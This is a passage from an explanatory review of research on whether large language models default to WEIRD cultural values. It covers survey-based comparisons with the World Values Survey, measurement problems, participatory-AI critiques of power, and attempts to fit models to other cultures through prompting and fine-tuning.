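# The critique of Western defaults in AI: cultural psychologists and participatory AI scholars

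## What do the critics mean by a WEIRD default?

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their advice reflects values. In this debate, a model's default means the values and habits of thought it shows when the user specifies no culture. Critics from two quite different fields argue that the usual default is WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), and that developers and researchers too easily mistake it for the human norm.

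Suppose a woman in Lagos tells a counselling chatbot that her parents want her to turn down a job abroad and stay near them. The chatbot replies that she should set boundaries, because her life is her own. Many people would give her the same answer, but many others, perhaps including most of her relatives, would hear it as encouragement to desert her family.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten dilemmas of this sort to three chatbots on behalf of users from ten countries and compared the advice with local survey answers. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria, although most of the prompts named the user's country. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, because two other language models did the scoring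 and the study compared the advice on each dilemma with answers to a single, loosely related survey question (views on divorce stood in for views on arranged marriage). The survey answers also ranked Japan as the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States. The chatbots gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than this ranking implied, and Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models encode an outdated stereotype of Japan, but poorly matched survey questions would produce the same result.

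The first group of critics are cultural psychologists around Mohammad Atari and Joseph Henrich. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues object to comparing AI with "humans" without saying which ones, and report that the answers of OpenAI's GPT most resemble those of people in WEIRD societies. Their complaint is about accuracy. On their view, the counselling chatbot wrongly treats one kind of family as representative of all families.

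The second group, scholars of AI ethics and participation around Abeba Birhane, would still object if the chatbot answered exactly as the woman's aunt would, because the woman had no say in whether the service should exist, what it treats as good advice or who profits from what she confides. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues argue that involving people in AI development means little unless it gives them power. Birhane was then at the Mozilla Foundation and University College Dublin, but three of her six co-authors worked at Google and the other three at its sister company DeepMind, so the critique came partly from inside the industry. The two groups also read each other's work. On what counts as harmful, Atari and colleagues cite a working paper by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, and the last two are among Birhane's Google co-authors.

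### The argument about psychology

The acronym WEIRD comes from a dispute within psychology that predates chatbots. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) starts from a count of who takes part in psychology experiments. In leading journals between 2003 and 2007, 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Many were undergraduates taking psychology courses. Researchers nevertheless presented the results as findings about people in general.

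A narrow sample does little harm if people are much the same everywhere, so the argument depends mainly on comparisons between populations, which found differences even in vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. Across many such tasks, Henrich and colleagues found WEIRD subjects at or near the extreme end of the range, with Americans often the most extreme.

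Some of the differences bear directly on the counselling chatbot. When psychologists ask people to describe themselves, Americans, Australians and Swedes tend to list traits and attitudes, whereas Maasai, Malaysian and East Asian respondents more often mention roles and relationships. In moral reasoning, secular, well-off Westerners rely heavily on what the anthropologist Richard Shweder and co-workers called an ethic of autonomy, which is concerned with rights and harm to individuals. The advice to "set boundaries" comes from this ethic. Elsewhere, an ethic of community, in which a person's role brings obligations, carries more weight. Atari and colleagues add that WEIRD people on average trust strangers more and are less loyal to their local groups.

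The 2010 paper makes narrower claims than its reputation suggests. It predicts that humans share a great deal, lists findings that hold across societies, and takes no position on what causes the differences. It also warns against reading its contrasts as a single scale running from WEIRD to non-WEIRD.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted the criticism of sampling but questioned what the experiments had measured. They suggested that people in different places may play economic games differently because they interpret the situation differently, not because of any deep psychological difference. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, found that the pool of participants had hardly changed since 2010, and argued that psychology's theories, methods and institutions are WEIRD too. If they are right, tests written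 in that tradition may be a poor way to measure how much a chatbot's responses differ from those of people worldwide.

### How a model could acquire a default

The critics' account of how a chatbot's sources shape its advice is a proposal, since nobody has traced a given piece of advice back to its sources. Atari and colleagues call the account "plausible" at one point and the most likely explanation at another.

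The default begins with who writes the training text. A model learns which continuations are common, so if most of the writing it sees about overbearing parents ends in a talk about boundaries, that becomes the likely reply. People without internet access contribute little to this text. *Which Humans?* cites a United Nations estimate that 3.6 billion people lacked access as of 2023. That number has since fallen to 2 billion, with 6.3 billion people online, according to ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. In *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, written for the Xinhua news agency, 王 (2026) reports ITU figures showing that 93% of people in high-income countries are online, but still only 32% in low-income ones. Access is only a rough guide to authorship, since many people who read online publish almost nothing.

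Estimates of how much of the web is in English depend heavily on the method of counting. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites, with Spanish second at 6%. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, counts web pages instead and estimates about 20% for English and 19% for Chinese. Neither figure measures the share of English in the text developers use to train models. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, concedes that large web datasets often overlook some languages and writes that Common Crawl, a foundation whose web archive many developers use, is working on the problem. English is also a weak proxy for Western values, since many Nigerians and Indians write in it.

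After the text stage, developers train the model further on example answers and human ratings. Commonly, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. They then adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If most raters prefer the reply about boundaries to the reply about duty, the chatbot will become more likely to give that kind of reply. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how mostly WEIRD raters yield a reward signal that favours one set of cultural assumptions.

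It is less clear whether the raters are mostly WEIRD. Birhane and colleagues cite research on how much of the industry's labelling and moderation work is done by people in low-income countries. Where such workers do the rating, the values may enter through a company's instructions to its raters, in which case a more international workforce would change little.

Two sets of experiments show that parts of this route can work. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagreed, by party, education or religion, and trained small models on answers from both groups, raising one group's share from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. On questions that the training had covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance, so that a 70% majority in the data tended to become a larger majority in the answers. Most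 of the exaggeration disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though the majority still prevailed. These results cannot establish how lopsided a commercial chatbot's data are.

Ratings do not erase what a model learned from text, either. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model on each base. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. The researchers found the same split in the underlying models before any human feedback,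 and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. This is evidence that early leanings last, but it does not show that they follow national lines, since both Llama and Gemma come from American companies.

Someone must also decide which replies are harmful. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports that judgements of offensiveness varied by world region even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and socio-economic status. Giving participants a definition of offensiveness narrowed the differences but did not remove them. A safety team in California might flag a reply that tells a grown woman to obey her father, while raters elsewhere might flag one that tells her to stop taking his calls.

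There is also evidence against this account. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested twelve models, including Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese model Yi. All the Chinese-made models landed on the same side of a standard chart of world values as the American ones. If training text alone set the default, we would expect some difference between the two groups, although Chinese developers may also train on a lot of English text. Nguyen and Ahmad concluded that a model's apparent culture depends at least as much on the survey instrument as on the training data.

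### How researchers measure values

Most of the evidence comes from comparing a model's answers to a questionnaire with people's answers to the same one, usually the World Values Survey (WVS). WVS interviewers ask representative samples of adults, mostly face to face, about family, religion, trust, politics and other topics. Atari and colleagues used the responses of 94,278 people in 65 nations from the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022.

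The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) is narrower. Its 36 items measure how much weight a person gives to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. *D3CODE* (2024) gave it to 4,309 people in 21 countries who also rated how offensive social media comments were, so analysts can relate each person's ratings to their moral concerns. A respondent who would tell the woman in Lagos to stay would probably score high on loyalty and authority.

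The cultural map, or Inglehart–Welzel chart, condenses ten survey items into two coordinates. One axis runs from survival values to self-expression, the other from traditional to secular-rational values. The items include happiness, trust, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. None covers what a grown daughter owes her parents, so a model's place on the map is at best indirect evidence about the counselling chatbot. That place can also be unstable. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of the prompt, one model moved 2.4 units, roughly the distance between some pairs of countries.

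Cultural distance is a single number for how far a country's survey answers differ from those of a reference country, which in this literature is the United States. The measure is convenient, but it places countries on the kind of single scale that Henrich and colleagues had cautioned against, and two countries equally far from the United States may have little in common with each other.

All these tools usually work with national averages, which may not describe anyone in the country. Suppose people rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly children are bound by their parents' wishes. If half the country answers 2 and half answers 8, the mean is 5, the same as in a country where everyone answers 5. A chatbot tuned to 5 would suit everyone in the second country and no one in the first. Americans also differ among themselves. According to the studies that Henrich and colleagues reviewed, Americans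 without a college education reason more often in terms of community and divinity than graduates do, and a survey in southeastern Michigan found working-class people more interdependent than middle-class people. The advice about boundaries may therefore be wrong for some people in Detroit as well as in Lagos.

### Participation as a question of power

The participation scholars draw on a different tradition that grew out of American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined participation as "a categorical term for citizen power" and ranked its forms by how much power they transfer. The two lowest of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, aim to win people over or to "cure" them. Informing, consultation and placation let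 people hear and be heard, but officials still make the decisions. Citizens first gain real power through partnership, and gain more through delegated power and then citizen control.

Attitude surveys belong to consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, and Arnstein distrusted them when officials used them alone. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what other options they had. Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. The same doubt applies to the first remedy that many readers of the psychologists' work would suggest. A company could ask thousands of Nigerians to choose between two counselling replies, but none of them could answer that the service should hand difficult cases to a local counsellor, or should not exist.

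Higher levels of participation would require a different role for the chatbot's users. If the company could ignore the advice of a panel of Nigerian family counsellors, that would be placation. If the panel could negotiate the guidelines and hold the company to them, that would be partnership. If it had a majority of the votes on whether and how to launch the service, it would have delegated power.

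Arnstein knew that her ladder was a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The second point leaves open who would speak for "Nigerian families" on such a panel. She also left out the obstacles to reaching the higher rungs, including racism and paternalism among officials and the difficulty of organising a representative and accountable citizens' group.

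Birhane and colleagues take her central point to be about power, and they warn of participation-washing, in which an organisation presents weak or exploitative involvement as real participation. One of their examples shows how the two critiques differ. Researchers used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to build ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled pictures that became a standard test for image recognition. Few groups of contributors have been more international, but publications about such datasets often do not discuss the workers at all.

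## Do language models answer like people in Western societies?

The cultural psychologists' case rests largely on *Which Humans?*, which Atari and colleagues posted online in September 2023. They treated a language model as one more country in the World Values Survey and looked for the real countries it most resembled. The main text calls the model only "GPT", but Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, lists it as GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first version of ChatGPT. Because the model is old, later studies have to show whether the results still hold.

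### Which countries did GPT resemble?

Atari and colleagues put the WVS questions to GPT through OpenAI's API and collected 1,000 answers to each, roughly the size of a national sample. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT's answers with those of people in 65 nations on 262 variables. A cluster analysis, which groups cases with the most similar answers, put GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis on separate sets of questions, with GPT especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

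Atari and colleagues computed the paper's main statistic in two steps. They first correlated GPT's average answers with each nation's, using all the variables. For example, suppose GPT's averages on four questions are 2, 4, 6 and 8. A nation that averages 3, 4, 7 and 8 has a correlation of 0.98 with GPT, while one that averages 5, 4, 7 and 6 has a correlation of 0.60.

In the second step, they correlated these similarity scores with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations. The correlation was r = -.70, so GPT tends to resemble a population less as that population's values get farther from American ones. Squaring r gives 0.49, which means cultural distance statistically accounts for about half of the variation between nations in how well GPT matched them. A rank-order version of the test gave -.72, and the relationship held after they corrected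 for the tendency of neighbouring countries to be alike.

This figure describes only how steadily the resemblance declines, and the decline can be steady even if GPT matches nobody very well. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the answers. In the invented example, a nation averaging 3, 5, 7 and 9 would correlate perfectly with GPT even though every one of its answers is a point higher. The abstract attaches the figure to "cognitive psychological tasks", but in the body of the paper, Atari and colleagues calculate it from the WVS answers, which concern values, politics and social attitudes. They report no such correlation for their cognitive tasks.

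In the paper, the UN's Human Development Index and the logarithm of income per head both predicted GPT's similarity to a nation better than cultural distance did, each with a correlation of .85. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) followed up this point with GPT-3.5 Instruct, 47 WVS questions and 64 countries and territories. The study scored each place separately on the five WEIRD traits and compared the full distribution of answers, not only the averages. Places that scored higher on any of the five traits tended to match the model better. After adjustment for the overlap between traits, only Rich and Western still made a clear difference, and Rich made the larger one. The model also matched Russia and East Asian populations relatively well.

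So the model's poor fit with people in Lagos may have more to do with Nigeria's poverty than with its being outside the West, although wealth and Westernness overlap too much to separate their effects cleanly with 64 cases. Qi and colleagues also looked for signs that the training text shaped the pattern. The share of a country's people who are online did not explain the pattern, and a rating of the country's internet freedom explained part of it but left a good deal unexplained.

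### Thinking styles and self-descriptions

Atari and colleagues went beyond attitudes and added two tasks on how people think. In the triad task, a participant sees three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and picks the two that are most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, and holistic to pair hair with shampoo, because people use one on the other. People in WEIRD societies make the analytic choice more often. The researchers gave GPT 20 triads, ran the task 1,100 times and compared the results with data from 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

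All the human samples came from visitors to a research website, except for the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, whom researchers interviewed individually. Visitors to such a site are unlikely to be typical of their countries. A more serious problem is that the researchers asked GPT the question in English. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which generative models gave more relational, context-aware answers to prompts in Chinese and more analytic ones to prompts in English. If that holds for triads, part of the similarity between GPT's thinking style and that of Dutch or Finnish people comes from the language of the question.

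The second task drew on the known contrast between people who describe themselves by traits and those who do so by roles. Human participants complete sentences that begin "I am". Atari and colleagues instead asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might identify themselves, and it mostly gave personal characteristics.

GPT was asked about "an average person", while the human participants described themselves. Malaysians who describe themselves mainly through their families might still list traits if asked about an average person, but nobody asked them. The paper presents the result as GPT's picture of the average human, which is a fair description. That picture is also relevant to a counselling chatbot, which has to guess what kind of person is asking. But the chart that sets GPT's answers beside people's self-descriptions compares answers to different questions, so the task needs a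 human control group that answers GPT's version.

### Closest to the West, but unlike any nation

In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues checked their clusters with a principal components analysis, which combines the survey questions into a few composite scales, ordered by how much of the variation each one captures. GPT looked Western on the first two scales, which cover 34.3% of the variation, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier among all the human populations. Its nearest neighbours were WEIRD populations, but it differed from them too. Summaries of the paper often omit this finding.

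One likely reason is that GPT's answers vary very little. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (2024), Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 a thousand times. Depending on the moral concern, its answers varied 43 to 121 times less than those of people from 19 populations, even at settings meant to produce the most variety. They argue that sampling a model repeatedly is like asking one participant the same question many times, and they list *Which Humans?* among the studies that sampled a model this way. Three people, including Atari, co-wrote both papers, so this is partly self-criticism.

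The lack of variety in models' answers can also distort averages. A country's average on a ten-point question usually falls in the middle because its people disagree, but a model that gives the same answer every time can have an average at the end of the scale. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked how justifiable homosexuality is, GPT-4o and three other models always answered 10, the most permissive option. No country is unanimous on that question, so a model's average can be more liberal than any country's.

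Training models to be harmless may also play a part. Atari and colleagues suggest that it could make models less like people in general, since people do say hateful and dangerous things. Consistent with this, Abdurahman and colleagues found that ChatGPT described itself on a personality test as more agreeable than conservatives, moderates or liberals described themselves.

### How stable are the answers?

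These survey comparisons assume that a model has a settled position that a survey can measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries and changed only the format. In one test they reversed the order of the options. In another, the model had to reply with either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

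The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models. One step on a four-point question is 0.33 on this scale, so a model that picks a single option can easily jump farther than the gap between national averages, which blend many people's answers. The experiment also measured only how far the answers moved, so it doesn't show whether a model that looked American in one format would look Nigerian in another. Still, a claim that a model is closer to Canada than to Germany relies on differences smaller than those a change of layout can produce.

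Khan and colleagues then tried a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated the results. Ratings on individualism versus collectivism, the contrast closest to the counselling chatbot, shifted when the models played a career coach or an applicant instead of a hiring manager, and when the scale had more or fewer points. They did not shift significantly when the models rated letters separately instead of in pairs, or when the models had to give reasons first.

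The researchers also examined extrapolation, the assumption that a model that resembles a culture on a few issues will resemble it on others. They sorted 65 countries into groups using six standard cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups using fewer dimensions. With only a few, they did little better than chance. This happened with both real survey scores and scores from models imitating each country, so it reflects how cultures vary as much as any fault in the models. The result weakens conclusions drawn from a handful of questions more than those drawn from a comparison on 262 variables.

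Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they forced a choice, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They do not conclude that surveys of models are worthless, and they allow that models may have stable preferences in narrower settings.

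### Noise, signal and a lean that all models share

Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on the problem. They started from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad put the same ten questions to twelve models and calculated, for each model and question:

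noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. The first, σ_seed, is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt runs ten times. The second, σ_prompt, is the spread across 30 versions of the instructions, which differ in tone and in how they describe the respondent. The third, σ_culture, is the spread between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the signal.

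Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question vary by 0.3 between runs and by 0.9 between wordings. If the models' averages have a spread of 1.5, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.5 = 0.8, and the model passes. In the real data, the ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question, and its highest value was 5.56. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two. Wording alone could change the result. The question about God was the noisiest when it was worded as "the role of God", but its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95 with the survey's original wording, "How important is God".

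The formula is limited in what it can prove because its "signal" contains no human answers. Suppose that, on the invented question, all the models' averages fall between 8 and 9, with a spread of 0.4, while the average in some country is 3. The ratio is now 1.2 / 0.4 = 3, a clear failure. Yet every model is at least five points away from that country, a gap too large for noise of 1.2 to close. A bias that all models share lowers the signal and raises the ratio. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank one model as more Western than another, but it cannot refute the claim that all of them lean the same way.

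The results support the psychologists on that claim. Two models could not be placed on the map because they did not answer certain questions: Llama 3.1 8B on homosexuality and abortion, and the Arabic-focused AceGPT on national pride. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half. The 2.4-unit shift with tone, from Mistral-7B, was the largest, while one of the Qwen models shifted by only 0.11. On average, friendly and combative tones both moved the models further towards self-expression.

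However, the models agreed on only one of the map's axes, which places them only somewhere within half of the map. On the traditional to secular-rational axis, they ranged from -1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for a small Qwen model. The evidence supports calling the models "self-expressive", but calling them "Western" goes a little beyond it. Every prompt was also in English and told the model that it was a human being, so some of the models' shared lean toward self-expression could come from the prompts.

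### Evidence from advice and stories

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so it matters whether the individualist lean also appears in ordinary replies. In Jeripity Venkata's study of ten dilemmas, the lean varied by topic. The gaps between the chatbots' advice and the survey answers were widest on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each on the five-point scale. On whether to challenge a manager, the three chatbots were slightly more deferential than survey respondents. The advice on defying one's parents over a career leaned towards individualism, even though it was compared with the same survey question about authority. The chatbots seem to favour independence in family matters but caution at work. Jeripity Venkata suggests that human resources guides and management forums in the training text may explain the caution. The two models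 that scored the advice agreed only moderately (r = .575), so small differences between topics deserve little weight.

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared free text from models with free text from people. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and translated each summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote down the moral, giving 588 morals in all. Readers can draw quite different lessons from the same story. In Aesop's fable, an ant that has worked all summer refuses to feed a hungry grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, while another concludes that those who have plenty should share.

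The researchers then measured how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to a typical person's answer than two people's answers in the same language were to each other. Human judges also liked the models' morals. But these morals varied much less between languages than people's did and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values, even though the prompts asked the models to respond as native speakers from the country in question.

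This can be reconciled with *Which Humans?*, where GPT was an outlier, if models tend to give one safe answer. A bland moral resembles everyone's a little, while equally uniform survey answers can produce averages that no population shares. Wu and Piper's results are better evidence that models answer alike than that they lean Western. Their task could hardly have detected a Western lean, because people who shared a language wrote morals only slightly more alike than people who did not (0.011 higher, on a measure that averaged 0.42 across languages).

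Won and Hu (2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They put 600 questions from an online advice forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 13 languages. One question came from someone whose boyfriend answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5 favoured an indirect approach when it answered in Korean, but favoured confrontation when it answered in English while playing a native Korean speaker. Won and Hu had no answers from Korean speakers to compare with either response, and they warn against treating the differences as facts about real communities.

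Tests against human data cover models from GPT-3 to the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though most use GPT-4o or something older. In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), Atari says his team repeated the WVS analysis with newer models and in Spanish and got largely the same results. The article does not name the models.

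## Can a model be made to fit other cultures, and at what cost?

In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues ask developers to draw training text and human raters from more varied populations, and ask anyone who calls a model's answers "human-like" to say which humans they mean. IT Brief Australia later quoted Atari telling people to "be allergic to the term human" when they generalise about AI. The advice matters most for questions without a right answer. A chemistry exam has the same answers in Lagos and Boston, but moral views vary between populations, so calling a model's moral advice "human-level" means little without specifying which humans.

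Atari and colleagues doubted that the problem would disappear as models grew. A larger model trained on more of the same text would keep the same bias, a pattern they called "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They were also sceptical of corrections made after training, because people disagree about what diversity means. In some countries it suggests race and ethnicity, while in more racially uniform ones it may suggest the divide between town and countryside. A team that corrects for race could miss the division that matters locally.

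The prediction about size has partly held up. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including three sizes of GPT-5.4. Size made no clear difference when they asked for the answers of a typical human or of an average person from a given country, but larger models tended to do better when the prompt described a person in detail.

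### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt and not the model. A user can write in the local language, hoping to draw on text by people who speak it, or use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person of a given nationality. In the early tests for *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, persona prompts brought the later GPT models' answers closer to those of local people for 71 to 81% of countries.

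In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 101 WVS questions, 13 countries and seven languages. One prompt gave only the question, in the local language. Others added that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. The researchers measured how far each answer was from those of the country's people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and checked whether the prompt brought it closer than a plain English question did.

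Prompting in the local language alone moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of local people. It changed GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average, but didn't bring them closer to the answers of people who speak the language. Persona prompts reduced the distance for all four models, by 0.019 to 0.059. Asking for a prediction of people's answers worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than a persona prompt. For GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction reduced the distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth.

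No prompt could have cut the distance to zero, because the researchers compared a single answer with the answers of a whole population. If half a country answers 2 and the other half answers 8 on a ten-point question, any answer in between is on average three points away from people's answers, or 0.33 on this scale. The gains were largest on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and small or negative on many questions about democracy and trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

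### Predicting the morals of 48 countries

A persona prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned about a country. To test that knowledge, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, including Atari, asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, answered every question ten times, for a total of 103,680 answers, according to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026). The researchers weighted the human data to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

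Each country's score is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared errors on all six moral concerns. For example, if a model's estimate is 0.3 too low on purity, 0.4 too low on equality and exact on the other four, the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

The distances were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in the West and to underestimate equality and purity in most of the world. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail says the models portray less WEIRD nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are" and should not replace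 human participants in research.

The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern when prompted in languages other than English. The team tested this by surveying another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompting the models in the same languages, which included Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The pattern also appeared across 63 countries with a different questionnaire, which treats morality as seven forms of cooperation, such as loyalty to family and returning favours.

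The human data also have weaknesses. People answered the main survey online, so the respondents may be better educated and more globally connected than their compatriots. Rating habits may also matter, since people in a country where almost any statement gets high marks will seem more morally concerned than people elsewhere. That could widen the gap in overall concern, but it doesn't explain well why estimates are too high on care and too low on purity.

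These results limit what persona prompts can be expected to achieve, because the team asked for a prediction, the framing that worked best for most of the models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested. Role-play would rely on the same faulty picture. If the woman in Lagos tells the chatbot that she is Nigerian, it may replace an American's values with an outsider's idea of a Nigerian's. Wedgwood and colleagues found some of their largest improvements for Jordan and Egypt, but a model that starts far from a country's values can improve a lot and still be wrong. The models they tested are also newer than GPT-4o, so the errors may have shrunk.

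One way around the problem is to give the model the knowledge it lacks. Abels and colleagues turned real people's answers to the questions behind the cultural map into short descriptions of what each person values. They told the models to answer as each of these people, then averaged the results. The averages predicted most countries' answers to other WVS questions better than prompting with a country label or a list of traits such as age and education. The improvement was largest for poorly represented countries such as Ghana. Once a prompt described a person's values, adding their nationality changed little. The method requires surveying the population first, and the researchers warn that it does not reliably predict individuals' answers. Still, the results suggest that a counselling chatbot would learn more by asking the woman what matters to her than where she lives.

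### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers turn survey records into training examples, each pairing a question and a description of a respondent with the answer that person gave. They then adjust the model so that its answers come closer to those the respondents gave.

Fitting a model to other cultures can take very little data and computing time. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on the five demographic groups that each model matched worst. Training Bielik, a Polish model, on fewer than 1,200 examples for 15 minutes on one graphics processor cut the error by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five groups. But the list of worst-matched groups then changed completely, from Americans to elderly Chinese people. The training had moved part of the error to people outside the target groups.

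Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a more basic problem. They trained six small models on WVS answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as people of various nationalities, ages and social classes. Training raised the models' scores by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point measure of how well their answers matched those of real respondents, with partial credit for near misses. But it also made the answers for different countries much more alike. The average difference between people from different countries was 37.9 points in the human data and 17.5 to 31.2 in the original models, but less than 11 in every trained model. In one trained version of Google's Gemma, the difference was only 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers whether it was answering as a Nigerian or a New Zealander.

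A model can therefore raise its score for matching cultures by ignoring them. Suppose 70% of a country's people say yes to a question, 30% say no, and nothing in their descriptions shows who will say which. A model that always says yes matches 70% of them. A model that says yes 70% of the time represents the country better, but it matches only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Training also reduced the average number of different options the models used per question from 2.06–2.66 to 1.06–1.71, compared with 3.61 for real respondents. The trained models did not always settle on the most popular answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always answered "not very much". For one Nigerian profile, a Qwen model's match fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training. A chatbot trained this way might suit some people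 in a culture and fail others.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues tested one training method on models with at most nine billion parameters, using 20 respondents per country. In principle, the usual training objective rewards a model for matching how often people give each answer, so the problem may come from the small dataset or from how the models choose their answers. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network, but they do not claim to have shown that this causes the loss.

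Other researchers have restored some variety without training. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, report that simple changes to the prompt reduce models' failure to capture the full range of people's responses, although one of their two datasets represents only Americans. Abels and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities instead. If p_k is the probability of option k, and r_k is its position on the scale, the corrected probability is:

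q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

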